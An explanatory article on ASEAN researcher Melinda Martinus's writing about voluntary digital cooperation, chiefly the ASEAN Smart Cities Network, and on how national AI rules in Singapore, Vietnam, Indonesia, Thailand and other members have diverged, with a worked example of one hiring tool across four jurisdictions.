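# Melinda Martinus and the divergence of AI rules across ASEAN member states

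## Who Melinda Martinus is and what she has written

Melinda Martinus is a Fellow at the ASEAN Studies Centre, a research group within the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. She studies cooperation among the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has had eleven member states since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Most of her work concerns climate policy, cities and regional institutions, with a smaller part on digital technology.

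ASEAN governments have taken very different approaches to artificial intelligence (AI). Vietnam has an AI Law, in force since March 2026, which the Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act* describes as the region's first binding legal framework on AI. Singapore relies on its Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI, and has revised it three times as newer kinds of system appeared. Indonesia's communications ministry has set out national principles in circular letters. Such differences in what the rules require, how binding they are or who enforces them are usually called regulatory divergence. Martinus's work is relevant because she has examined why a voluntary digital scheme, a network of smart cities, works better in some ASEAN countries than in others.

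### From Indonesian cities to ASEAN

Martinus came to regional politics from urban research. Before joining ISEAS, she was a programme manager at the Kota Kita Foundation, an Indonesian non-profit concerned with cities, and a researcher at the Center for Metropolitan Studies at Tarumanagara University in Jakarta, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's short biography, *Melinda Martinus*. That background shows in her choice of cases, since she tends to assess an ASEAN programme by asking what a particular city gained from it. Salzburg Global's biography, also titled *Melinda Martinus*, lists regional integration, smart cities and digitalisation among her interests. A newer biography at the Lowy Institute lists sustainable development and climate governance first.

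She is also production editor of ASEANFocus+, a series of short analyses that the centre publishes on Fulcrum, the institute's commentary site. She co-edits two annual surveys, the Southeast Asia Climate Outlook and the State of Southeast Asia. The second polls policy and opinion leaders across the region on ASEAN and the major powers. Its latest edition, *The State of Southeast Asia* (2026), by Lin, Martinus and colleagues, came out on 7 April 2026.

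Fulcrum's contributor page for Martinus lists 58 articles, up from 40 in the 2024 version of the page. Several of the recent ones are commentaries on ASEAN summits that she wrote with her colleagues Joanne Lin, who coordinates the centre, and Kristina Fong. The commentaries don't indicate who wrote which part, so the views in them belong to all three.

The three covered separate areas. In October 2025, when Lin, Martinus and Fong (2025) published *47th ASEAN Summit*, Martinus was still Lead Researcher in Socio-cultural Affairs and Fong was Lead Researcher for Economic Affairs. The titles follow ASEAN's division of its work into political-security, economic and socio-cultural "communities". Digital trade belongs to the economic community, which probably explains why AI governance became Fong's subject at the centre.

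### How ASEAN makes decisions

ASEAN has no legislature, and its members keep full sovereignty over their domestic law. They make joint decisions by consensus, so a proposal goes ahead only if no member objects. The chair rotates every year. Malaysia held it in 2025, the Philippines took over for 2026, and Singapore follows in 2027. Each chair sets its own theme and priorities, so a project that needs several years of steady attention has to continue under several chairs with different priorities.

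The permanent staff can do little to make up for this. In a commentary on the May 2025 summit, *Malaysia's ASEAN Chairmanship*, Lin, Martinus and Fong write that the ASEAN Secretariat has modest funding and depends on outside partner governments for programmes requiring technical expertise. They conclude that it has limited ability to coordinate projects across borders or to monitor whether members carry out what they agreed. For regulation, the weak monitoring may matter more than the shortage of money, because a government faces no consequences for ignoring a regional guide if nobody checks how it has been applied.

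Formal treaties can stall too. The same three writers give an example in *ASEAN's Collective Resilience Agenda* (2026), published after a summit held during a Middle East crisis that threatened oil supplies. ASEAN's petroleum security agreement, which members had discussed for years, had still not entered into force in May 2026 because some of them had not completed ratification. By then, ASEAN leaders were calling for faster ratification and interim arrangements. Progress on the planned regional power grid has also been uneven, which the writers attribute partly to differences in national regulation, along with financing gaps, missing infrastructure and worries about energy security. They recommend that members harmonise their technical and regulatory standards, which means making national rules the same or nearly the same. This is the most demanding way to deal with divergence, because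 some members have to give up rules they already have.

Martinus reached a similar conclusion in Fulcrum's *ASEAN in 2026*, written with Indira Zahra Aridati, a research officer at the centre. They write that ASEAN's diplomatic contributions often look incremental, and they point to consensus decisions, institutional limits and reliance on the rotating chair. Their example was the border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand, not software regulation, but the complaint recurs across subjects and other observers share it. A July 2026 commentary from RSIS (2026), an international studies school in Singapore, describes an "operationalisation gap" in ASEAN, in which members can build frameworks but have found it hard to make them work under pressure.

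In this system, uneven national rules are normal. Any government can pass an AI law without asking its neighbours, and any government can withhold its consent from a regional treaty. The rules that all eleven members can accept are usually soft law, meaning guides, principles and frameworks that carry no legal penalty. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the organisation released in February 2024, is soft law, so members can adopt as much of it as they like.

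How much a member can take on also depends on its state capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, money and legal authority its government has to make and enforce rules. Capacity differs greatly across the region. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* found that ASEAN countries are unevenly ready for AI. Timor-Leste is an extreme case. Writing about its admission, Lin, Martinus and Fong said that ASEAN now had to deliver on its promises of capacity-building for the new member to take any meaningful part in decisions. Two governments could therefore endorse the same guide in good faith and end up with quite different rules because only one has a technical regulator.

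### Her writing on digital technology

Martinus published most of her digital pieces in 2020. According to the South China Morning Post's list of her articles, the earliest appeared on 12 January and dealt with China's offer to support the ASEAN Smart Cities Network, a voluntary network launched by ASEAN in 2018 with 26 pilot cities. The United States, Australia and South Korea were also backing the network. She welcomed China's help provided that China first earned some trust in Southeast Asia, a condition she put in the headline.

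On 22 April 2020 Martinus published a commentary on city diplomacy to accompany a longer paper on the network, published the day before. She noted that ASEAN projects mostly run between national governments, whereas the network paired city governments directly with companies. She judged the results good so far, but thought ASEAN was a beginner at carrying out projects locally. Later that year, in a commentary on ASEAN cities' responses to Covid-19, she praised the network for letting cities define programmes to suit local conditions "instead of setting standardised guidelines".

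Martinus viewed variety less favourably when she wrote about digital payments. In *Digital Payments Can Accelerate Master Plan for ASEAN Connectivity*, dated 1 September 2020, she cites a forecast by Google, Temasek and Bain that digital payments in Southeast Asia would grow from US$600 billion in 2019 to US$1 trillion by 2025. She adds that lockdowns had pushed more people towards paying electronically. Three kinds of company were competing for this business. Ride-hailing firms such as Grab and Gojek had built wallets into their apps and were signing up small merchants. Banks had their own services, such as PayLah from Singapore's DBS. The third group was technology and fintech companies, which ranged from Apple, with Apple Pay, to local firms such as PayMaya in the Philippines.

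Martinus grants that this choice is useful, especially for people without a bank account. She worries, however, that the growing number of providers with separate systems makes seamless payments between countries harder to achieve. Such payments are a goal of the Master Plan for ASEAN Connectivity, a regional programme for linking the members' economies. She gives the example of Gojek, whose Indonesian customers could not use their wallets to pay for rides in Singapore or send money to its customers in Thailand. The only cross-border plan she could cite was a link between Singapore's PayNow and Thailand's PromptPay, two systems that move money between bank accounts by mobile phone number. The link was on trial at the time and due to launch later that year. She ends by urging ASEAN governments and businesses to consolidate "the much-fragmented digital payment systems".

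The piece is short and leaves out a good deal. The fragmentation she describes is mainly commercial, and she does not discuss the licensing or data rules that may have helped confine each wallet to its home country. She also does not say which ASEAN body should handle the consolidation, or what would persuade a company with a large domestic market to open its system to rivals. Her one promising example came from two countries acting by themselves rather than from ASEAN as a whole.

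Martinus calls the missing quality interoperability. In payments, this is the technical ability of one system to exchange money and data with another. In regulation, it means arranging different national rules so that complying with one country's rules counts towards, or does not conflict with, complying with another's. Because the rules can stay different, interoperability is a more modest aim than harmonisation, and a more realistic one given that ASEAN decides by consensus.

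Two months later she turned to a subject in which governments were more directly involved. *The intricacies of 5G development in Southeast Asia* (13 November 2020) covered the region's new mobile networks at a time when the United States was pressing other countries to keep out Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. An extract, *Huawei and 5G*, appeared in the South China Morning Post five days later and shows that operators had responded differently. In Singapore, Singtel chose Ericsson while M1 and StarHub chose Nokia, although the minister responsible said the government had excluded no vendor. Malaysia's Axiata planned to use two suppliers, and Globe Telecom in the Philippines planned to buy one-fifth of its 5G equipment from companies other than Huawei. Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE still dominated the regional market.

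Martinus expected more contests of this kind and recommended that ASEAN begin "exploring mechanisms to standardise compliance and diversify risks". This is the closest her digital writing comes to calling for common technology rules. The recommendation is vague, because the extract does not specify what companies would comply with, such as a security standard or a procurement rule, and "exploring mechanisms" commits nobody to much. The case is more useful here because it introduces another cause of divergence, pressure from outside powers. Countries with the same technical needs may choose differently because their relations with Washington and Beijing differ, and adding ministry staff would not change that.

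Her position on common standards therefore varied with the subject. She liked the smart cities network's lack of them but wanted more in payments and 5G. These views are compatible because a city's flood-warning system works just as well if another city builds a different one, whereas a payment system is less useful if systems in other countries cannot process its payments. She does not spell out this reasoning, but it implies that the case for common rules depends on how much crosses the border. That varies within AI, since a chatbot company may sell the same model in all eleven member states, while a hospital's diagnostic tool may never be used outside the country that approved it.

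After 2020 her newspaper articles were about other subjects, including green recovery from the pandemic, summit diplomacy and migrant workers. She returned to the network of cities in December 2025 with a book chapter, *Singapore's Role in City Diplomacy* (2025), which is the fullest statement of her views on voluntary digital cooperation.

### Artificial intelligence in her work

Martinus mentions AI in only one publication, and briefly: the commentary on Malaysia's chairmanship, written with Lin and other colleagues. The commentary lists long-term challenges that ASEAN's socio-cultural community means to address over the next two decades. These include ageing populations, the gap between city and countryside, the future of work, climate change, and the ethical implications of AI, such as cultural appropriation and discrimination. The commentary does not discuss what rules AI might need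 or who should make them. There is no known article, interview or panel in which Martinus addresses AI regulation.

The centre's main author on that subject is Fong, whose paper *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* (2026) appeared in February 2026 and examines the policies of governments in the region. ISEAS (2022) recorded that The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, referred to Martinus's 5G paper in a February 2022 article on what the rivalry between the United States and China over AI means for Southeast Asia.

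Martinus's account of uneven digital cooperation may also explain why AI rules diverge among ASEAN members, though this is an inference from her work rather than her opinion. The explanation might fit because AI rules come out of the same institutions, with the same consensus requirement and the same gaps in capacity. But those gaps don't easily explain why Singapore, which has about as much capacity to regulate as any government in the region, has chosen voluntary guidance while Vietnam has passed a binding law.

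## 2018 to 2025: her account of the ASEAN Smart Cities Network

In December 2025, CIDOB, a research institute in Barcelona, published Martinus's chapter on Singapore and the smart cities network. Much of it is about whether cities can conduct their own diplomacy. The more practical middle part describes what happened when ASEAN invited cities with very different budgets, staff and legal powers into a voluntary digital scheme.

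The chapter cites her 2020 paper, *ASEAN Smart Cities Network: A Catalyst for Partnerships*, on foreign funding. In the accompanying commentary, Martinus pointed to two partnerships as signs of success. Chonburi in Thailand was working with the Japanese city of Yokohama on a smart industrial city, and Banyuwangi in Indonesia had partnered with the publisher John Wiley & Sons to develop e-learning. She suggested that the network might help close the development gap between ASEAN's members, but by 2025 she was warning that it could reproduce that gap.

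### How the network operates

Singapore proposed the network in November 2017, shortly before taking the ASEAN chair. Under the concept note (ASEAN, 2019), each government would nominate up to three cities, including its capital, though Malaysia entered four. Each city would have a chief smart city officer, and each country would have a senior official as its national representative. At a five-day workshop in Singapore in May 2018, the cities would write action plans running to 2025, with guidance from the national representatives.

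The plans set out projects in fields such as transport, energy and digital government. Once a year the cities present them to ASEAN governments and outside partners, and city officials can talk directly to investors and technology companies. The city and its partner are responsible for any resulting project and have to find the money themselves. Martinus describes the network as a platform for exchanging knowledge and matching projects with backers. It does not provide funding or make regulations, and its common document, the ASEAN Smart Cities Framework, is a "non-binding guide" (ASEAN, 2018).

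Martinus writes that the network grew from 26 cities to 31 by 2024. ASEAN put membership at 38 in January 2026, including Dili, the capital of Timor-Leste. In a monitoring report, the ASEAN Smart Cities Network (2025) counted 134 projects as of September 2025, of which 108 were under way, 18 complete and eight still in planning. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much the network has achieved, because the concept note allowed cities to build their plans from existing blueprints, and some of the projects might have gone ahead without the network. The projects also vary widely, from a marine "digital twin" in Singapore to concrete roads in Luang Prabang.

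### What Singapore wanted from it

Martinus gives four motives for Singapore's effort. The first is regional influence, since the network lets Singapore shape urban policy outside the usual diplomacy between governments. The second is economic, because closer ties between cities spread technology and strengthen Singapore's position at the centre of the regional economy. The third is to export its way of governing cities, which she describes as technocratic and driven by infrastructure. She treats exporting it as a form of soft power. The fourth, which Singapore's neighbours could share, is to coordinate responses to problems that cross borders, such as climate change and digital transformation.

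Interviews from the network's early years support much of this. *How Transboundary Learning Occurs* (Tan, Taeihagh and Sha, 2021) draws on 19 interviews with officials, business people and researchers in seven ASEAN countries. The interviews showed that people largely saw the network as an extension of Singapore's soft power. One interviewee said that the Centre for Liveable Cities, the Singapore government body that supplied much of the network's expertise, also aimed to create a larger market for Singaporean companies. However, 11 of the 19 interviewees were based in Singapore, so the study is better evidence of Singapore's aims than of its neighbours' views.

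The framework shows how Singapore could influence the other members without compelling them. According to the Centre for Liveable Cities' *ASEAN Smart Cities Network* (2018), the centre prepared the first draft with Singapore's foreign ministry and consultants from Ernst & Young, and the members then negotiated it over several rounds. The other members could change the text, but they started from Singapore's idea of a smart city. In *Scaling smartness, (de)provincialising the city?*, Kong and Woods (2021) use the network as a case of "technocratic regionalism", their term for regional integration led by technology.

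### Why some cities get more out of it than others

The obstacle Martinus raises most often is voluntary participation, which she thinks leads to uneven engagement, weak follow-through and a lack of coherent policy. A city can sign an agreement and then lose interest without penalty, so its partners have difficulty planning around its promises. Tan, Taeihagh and Sha found that the network had no official procedure for following up agreements made at its annual meetings, and that even the Centre for Liveable Cities had limited knowledge of their progress. Martinus gives the drawbacks of voluntary participation more weight in the chapter than in her 2020 articles.

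Many cities also lack money of their own, technical expertise and digital infrastructure. This is a serious handicap in a network that works by matchmaking, because a city must first describe its problem in a proposal that somebody will finance. Tan, Taeihagh and Sha heard that many ASEAN bureaucracies could not write such proposals, and that smart city officers in some countries changed jobs often, leaving their successors to start again. Singapore ran a workshop in 2019 to teach proposal writing. Martinus observes that well-resourced cities such as Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta attract more attention from foreign partners and have more say over the agenda, while weaker ones risk becoming followers.

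The staff shortage continues after the equipment arrives. Sihanoukville in Cambodia has a network of 433 street cameras, but several have been damaged or stolen, and the ASEAN Smart Cities Network reported an urgent need to train the system's operators.

Martinus writes that cities in Vietnam and Laos are directly subordinate to the state, which limits what a city officer can promise a partner. For example, Ho Chi Minh City has been coordinating with central ministries to make sure that its new emergency response centre complies with national law and telecommunications policy. This is probably sensible for an emergency service, but it gives the ministries a say in the timetable.

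Martinus finds that political fragmentation weakens coordination and decision-making in Indonesia and the Philippines, even though both countries have given their local governments more legal power. She doesn't give an example, but Tan, Taeihagh and Sha describe a similar problem in large countries, where a common programme may involve many agencies, each with its own reporting line. Even when decentralisation frees a city from one superior, the city can still need many other bodies to agree.

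Even a project that the whole network has endorsed may need approval from the national government. Martinus attributes this to ASEAN's practice of reaching consensus between states, and says that it makes cities slower and less independent. The network was also designed this way. National governments chose the cities, and their representatives guided the action plans. South-South Galaxy's entry *ASEAN Smart Cities Network*, which lists Singapore's foreign ministry as the contact, describes the network as "a set of national systems". Martinus's claim that the network sometimes bypasses relations between states is only partly true, because a national government can usually stop a project it dislikes.

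The network depends on foreign money. South Korea, Australia, the United States and Japan have helped to cover its costs. Martinus considers this a pragmatic answer to tight budgets, but one that may give donors influence over the work. Japan's aid agency also supported a city data platform in Siem Reap, and the United States Trade and Development Agency paid for the design of a similar system in Johor Bahru. Because the network's framework is only a guide, the two cities do not have to make their systems compatible. Donors can therefore unintentionally add to technical differences between countries.

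### The Huawei cameras

Martinus illustrates the pressure from outside powers with a dispute in the Philippines. Davao City and Metro Manila faced controversy over choosing Huawei to supply city-wide surveillance cameras. The system was meant to improve public safety, but opponents raised concerns about cybersecurity, data privacy and Chinese technology in critical infrastructure. She cites a December 2018 newspaper article reporting that the Senate would investigate the 20-billion-peso deal.

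Cities buy camera systems to deal with crime and traffic, but when the supplier is Chinese, the purchase becomes a question of national security and national politicians have a reason to intervene. Local officials then face a delay that has little to do with whether the cameras work. Martinus describes the dilemma as balancing urgent local needs against geopolitical sensitivities while rival partners pull in different directions. RSIS's *ASEAN Smart Cities* (2020) identified the same problem, arguing that geopolitical tension, mainly over technologies such as 5G and standards of governance, had overshadowed the region's smart city goals.

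The case supports her argument less well than she suggests. She connects this rivalry to the network's reliance on foreign donors, but she does not show that the network arranged or paid for the cameras. A country could have the same dispute over Huawei without belonging to any network of cities. The case does show that the network was of little help once the dispute began, because it had no binding rules on procurement, data or surveillance that either side could appeal to.

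Cambodia's telecommunications ministry is helping Sihanoukville buy 100 street cameras that use AI. The ASEAN Smart Cities Network can publicise the project and help the city find partners, but it cannot set conditions for how the police use the images.

### Whether Singapore's model can travel

Martinus doubts that other cities can copy Singapore, because its planning system is highly centralised and well funded. Elsewhere in the region, planners deal with informal settlements, disputes over land ownership and weak enforcement of building and zoning rules. Digital planning tools do little to solve these problems. A city that buys the software Singapore uses may still lack reliable records of land ownership, or inspectors to act on the software's findings.

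As a sovereign state, Singapore also has powers that no other city in the network has. Martinus draws on work by the geographers Martinez and Bunnell to argue that Singapore's city diplomacy depends on its sovereignty. Its smart nation office reports directly to the prime minister's office, whereas Tan, Taeihagh and Sha note that many of its counterparts sit inside municipal or provincial governments and lack a similar mandate.

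She also objects to the priorities of Singapore's approach, which values order, efficiency and control. Jakarta, Manila and Ho Chi Minh City have to deal with floods, public health risks and poor infrastructure, all of which affect people with low incomes most. She warns that a smart city programme that concentrates on efficiency may widen inequalities. She asks whether Singapore's influence is "truly transformative or primarily symbolic" and leaves the question open.

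She nevertheless thinks the network was worth creating. It gave cities a formal place in ASEAN and lets them learn from one another while keeping control of their own projects. She also believes its informality allows ASEAN to respond faster than its usual procedures would. This is plausible, but she does not compare how long the two take. The training is better documented, with 144 local officials and urban practitioners having completed short courses by 2025 under a programme with South Korean support.

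Martinus writes that the network risks becoming a "showcase platform" unless it has ways to include weaker cities, build their capacity and connect their projects to ASEAN's own policymaking. She proposes stronger institutions around the voluntary scheme but does not propose making it compulsory.

### From city governments to AI regulators

The comparison that follows is an inference from Martinus's account of the network.

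Some of the obstacles she describes largely disappear at the national level. A ministry drafting AI rules is part of the central government, so it does not need the central government's permission. In Vietnam, the concentration of authority that limits Da Nang or Ho Chi Minh City could even make it easier for the national government to pass one law and apply it everywhere. In Indonesia and the Philippines, where authority is fragmented, national regulators can act without the agreement of every city, but rival ministries may still dispute who is in charge of AI.

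The problems of weak finances and scarce expertise apply more directly to AI regulation. A regulator needs people who can examine an AI system, much as a city needs people who can write a fundable proposal. But writing a law takes less money and expertise than enforcing it, so a government with few specialists might still pass an ambitious AI law and then struggle to apply it, a problem that comparing only the texts of laws would not reveal.

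ASEAN's AI guidance is also voluntary, which may be a greater weakness than it is for the smart cities network. An active city can hope to gain a partner, training or an investor from the network, but a government that follows the AI guidance closely can expect no such reward unless companies or trading partners come to value it.

National governments face at least as much pressure from outside powers as cities do, since they also have to choose between foreign technology suppliers. The doubts about Singapore's model are relevant too, because Singapore has developed a voluntary AI framework and testing toolkit that its neighbours could copy. Voluntary guidance may work well where companies have compliance staff and expect the state to step in if they behave badly, but it may achieve little for a government without that credibility.

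Most of these obstacles explain why some participants do less than others. If her account applied unchanged to AI, the countries with the most capacity would have the most developed rules, and the others would be developing similar rules more slowly.

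## 2019 to 2026: how national AI rules diverged

Singapore published the region's first detailed AI guidance in January 2019. In July 2024, Vietnam published a draft law that classified AI by risk. *AI governance approaches across Asean are increasingly diverging* (Damazo-Santos and Tempati, 2024) contrasts Vietnam's draft with Singapore's light-touch approach and the mixed approaches then under discussion in Thailand and Indonesia. Both countries are still working on their rules.

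### Singapore: guidance and a testing kit

The Model AI Governance Framework starts from two principles: AI-assisted decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should serve human interests. An organisation that follows it gives named people responsibility for its AI systems, decides how much human involvement each decision needs, manages its data and models, and tells the people affected that it is using AI.

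Deciding how much to involve people takes the most judgement. The organisation considers how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A shop might let software recommend products unchecked, whereas a hospital would leave the diagnosis to a doctor and treat the software's output as advice. In intermediate cases, a person can supervise the system and take over when something goes wrong. A second edition in 2020 added more worked examples, and a companion guide turned the advice into questions for companies to ask themselves.

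Generative AI complicated this scheme because a company that deploys a chatbot has usually bought the model from someone else and cannot inspect its training data. In May 2024 Singapore published a separate framework that divides responsibility among model developers, the companies that deploy their models and cloud providers. It also covers incident reporting, independent testing and ways to mark AI-generated content. Singapore added a version for agentic AI in January 2026. Agents can take actions such as changing a database or making a payment, so the new guidance focuses on limiting what an agent can access and deciding when a person must approve its next step.

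AI Verify, which Singapore launched in 2022, lets companies check themselves against such principles through process checks and technical tests. In the process checks, a company documents, for example, who approved a system and how users can complain. The technical tests examine the model for fairness, explainability and robustness. A fairness test might compare how often the model wrongly rejects men and women, and a robustness test might alter the inputs slightly to see whether the results change sharply. The original software handled conventional prediction models but not chatbots, so Singapore added a toolkit for testing large language models in 2024.

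Companies normally run AI Verify on their own systems, and the report is not a certificate. The toolkit does not set a minimum ethical standard and cannot guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. Its results also depend on the test data, so a hiring model that treats groups equally on past applications from Singapore could still treat applicants in Hanoi unfairly.

A company that ignores Singapore's voluntary AI guidance still has legal duties under the Personal Data Protection Act over the personal data in its systems. The country's data protection commission enforces the act. Fong notes that the commission also produced the framework and AI Verify, jointly with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the media and telecommunications regulator. Singapore has kept adding voluntary guides for particular sectors. In March 2026 it issued one on generative AI in legal work and a new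 edition of its healthcare guidelines, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Member States Advance National AI Ethics and Sectoral Guidance* (2026).

### Vietnam: a binding law in stages

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, from Rajah & Tann Asia, traces many of the law's concepts to the European Union's AI Act. Fong points out that Vietnam has fewer risk classes than the EU and assigns them by a system's impact rather than its use. Fong also notes that Vietnam deals with prohibited systems separately, so its risk classes apply only to lawful ones.

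AI systems fall into three risk classes. A system is high risk if it could seriously harm life, health, property, legal rights, or national or public interests, and medium risk if it could mislead or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low risk. Providers must classify their own systems before deployment, according to VietnamPlus, a state news site. They must also notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of medium- and high-risk systems.

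Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Only high-risk systems on a list approved by the prime minister also need a conformity assessment, a formal check that they meet the technical requirements, according to Asia News Network's *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence*. The drafters did not fix a list of technologies in the law itself because it would soon have gone out of date.

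They also dropped a proposal for an independent national AI committee, leaving the science ministry to coordinate oversight. The law promotes AI as well as regulating it, with measures including a development fund, vouchers for start-ups and supervised trials in which companies can be exempt from some of the rules. The ministry leading supervision will therefore also have an interest in the industry's growth. VietNamNet reported that violators would face disciplinary action, administrative penalties or criminal prosecution under the draft law.

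Vietnam issued detailed rules after its AI law was in force. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May, as the first detailed guidance on applying the law. The ministry opened consultation on the list of high-risk systems on 9 February, and the prime minister issued the list on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister issued Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The list took effect on 15 August as Decision 33 and covers six sectors, according to *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

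For five and a half months, companies had a law on high-risk AI but no list of which systems needed the formal check. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, counts 46 entries on the list. High-risk systems already in use have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in education, healthcare and banking. Few existing systems have had to meet the full requirements so far, so it is too early to judge how well Vietnam can enforce them.

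Even Vietnam uses some soft law. Article 26 of the act, as translated in Việt Nam News' *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence*, provides for a national ethics framework on principles such as preventing harm and respecting human rights. The science ministry issued the framework as a circular on 10 March 2026. The US-ASEAN Business Council reported that it binds state agencies and providers of public services, but that foreign organisations are only encouraged to apply it.

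### Indonesia and Thailand: long drafting

Indonesia published a national AI strategy in 2020 that runs to 2045. Its priorities are health, public administration, education, food security and smart cities, but it creates no duties for companies. In December 2023 the communications ministry issued a circular letter on AI ethics. The letter lists values such as inclusivity, transparency, accountability and protection of personal data, and carries no penalty of its own. The Financial Services Authority added AI governance guidance for banks in 2025. Banks have more reason than most companies to take such guidance seriously, since the same authority supervises the rest of their business.

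The government then planned two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one containing a national roadmap. In February 2026, Fong expected the president to sign them early that year. By late June, the ministry had sent drafts to the State Secretariat (Juwita, 2026, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*). At the end of October, the government was still preparing both documents and relying on its electronic transactions and data protection laws (ANTARA News, 2026, *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare*). Nezar Patria, the deputy communications minister, said officials wanted to map the technology first so that regulation would not become too burdensome.

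On 17 November 2026 the Indonesian parliament's communications commission proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme, according to *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026). Dave Laksono, the commission's deputy chair, argued that Indonesia was falling behind neighbours such as Malaysia and Singapore, which he said had detailed legal frameworks for AI. Neither country has an AI act, and Laksono did not mention Vietnam. The head of parliament's legislation body replied that the bill could join the short-term list only if the required academic paper was ready, and would otherwise go on the medium-term list. The commission still has bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting to finish.

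Thailand has a national AI action plan for 2022 to 2027. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency, a government body, runs an AI Governance Clinic that helps organisations apply voluntary guidelines on AI ethics and generative AI. Work on an AI law began in 2023 but made little progress for two years. The agency later said that it had used the EU's AI Act as a template and needed to adapt it to Thai conditions. It held a public consultation in 2025 and was revising the draft principles when Fong wrote.

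The draft would let each sector's regulator decide which uses are high risk. According to Fong, the reasoning is that regulators know their own industries, and that misclassifying systems could burden businesses and hold back economic activity. However, two regulators could treat similar software differently. In July 2026, the Tech for Good Institute still counted Thailand among the countries proposing a law.

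### Malaysia and the Philippines

Malaysia is moving from guidelines towards a statute. It issued National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics in September 2024, built on seven principles, and set up a National AI Office the same year. The office has been preparing an AI Governance Bill that would assign responsibility across an AI system's life cycle, classify systems by risk and require incident reports. In July 2026 the government still expected to bring it to parliament that year. The bill would fit an older pattern that Farlina Said describes in a chapter of Nachiappan's *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (2026), in which Malaysian law often defines misconduct in general terms and leaves the exact practices to guidelines, which the government can change more easily.

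The Philippines has a national AI strategy roadmap aimed mainly at economic growth, according to *Beyond the Matrix*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. AI legislation there was still at the proposal stage in July 2026.

### The five members with the least in place

Brunei has no national AI strategy, but it published a guide on AI governance and ethics in 2025 and gazetted a data protection order the same year. The guide cites the ASEAN AI Guide as a key source.

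Cambodia and Laos are drafting AI strategies after completing UNESCO assessments of their readiness for AI. Both have digital economy plans that mention AI without much detail. Laos has a law protecting electronic data, but Cambodia had not yet implemented a data protection law when Fong wrote in February 2026.

Fong wrote that Myanmar was still developing an AI strategy, but the Tech for Good Institute listed it in July as having none. Myanmar also had no data protection law in force.

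Timor-Leste has no AI strategy either, and its digital plan to 2032 does not mention AI explicitly. It also had no data protection law in force. Fong cites a United Nations estimate that only 34 per cent of its people used the internet in 2023, compared with 58.5 per cent in Myanmar, the next lowest in ASEAN. She thinks Timor-Leste will need to improve basic digital services before it plans for AI.

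### One hiring tool in four countries

Suppose a Singapore company sells software that scores job applications and recommends whom to interview, and wants to sell the same product to employers in Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand.

In Singapore, the company needs no approval for the AI. The company and its customers must follow the Personal Data Protection Act when handling applicants' data. The Model Framework recommends that they decide whether a recruiter reviews each rejection, and they could use AI Verify to check for differences between groups of applicants. Both are voluntary, although a large employer might refuse to buy the tool without some evidence of testing.

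In Vietnam, the company must classify the tool before deploying it, and Decree 142 covers foreign firms. A system that decides who gets an interview could plausibly affect legal rights, so the company cannot assume the tool is low risk. It must also check the tool against the 46 entries in Decision 33, because a listed system may need a conformity assessment. An AI Verify report might help the company prepare its documents, but it does not replace that assessment. If the tool is high risk and was in use before the law took effect, the deadline would normally be 1 March 2027. Vietnam's data protection law also requires employers to delete the data of applicants they do not hire, unless the applicants agree otherwise.

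Indonesia does not require companies to classify their AI systems, but its 2022 data protection law gives people a right to object to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. An employer that lets software reject applicants without human review therefore takes a greater legal risk than one whose recruiters make the decision. The ministry's circular covers transparency and accountability in general terms. If the customer is a bank, its supervisor's AI guidance also matters.

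Thailand's data protection act applies to job applicants' information, and the country's AI guidelines are voluntary. It is harder to predict how the draft law would apply, because hospitals, banks and factories might all use the same hiring tool, and it is unclear which sector's regulator would decide whether the tool is high risk.

The company could probably sell one version of the software in all four countries if it built in human review and kept good records. Most of the extra work would be legal, and most of that would be in Vietnam. A large supplier can spread the cost over many customers, but a start-up might delay entering Vietnam.

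### Choice and capacity

In her February 2026 analysis, Fong finds that ASEAN governments' AI rules have more in common than the contrast between Singapore and Vietnam suggests. Governments draw on many of the same sources, including the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's ethics recommendation and American risk-management guidance. She writes that the EU's risk-based approach has been the most influential, and that Japan and South Korea have contributed a stronger emphasis on innovation. Each government then adapts these models to its own priorities and institutions. She also sees a common pattern emerging, in which governments build non-binding AI guidance on binding laws in areas such as personal data and cybersecurity.

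This explains why the countries' principles are similar but their legal duties differ. One government can leave transparency to companies while another requires them to notify a ministry. The divergence that Damazo-Santos and Tempati described was in legal duties.

Outside powers have a clearer effect on which technology countries in the region choose than on the text of their rules. Fong finds that China's governance proposals have had little influence in the region, although its cheap, openly available models appeal to companies there. Malaysia announced in May 2025 that its national AI system used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October it signed a trade agreement under which the United States can raise tariffs if Malaysia makes preferential economic deals with countries that threaten essential American interests. The agreement could limit which suppliers Malaysia works with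 even if its AI bill never mentions them.

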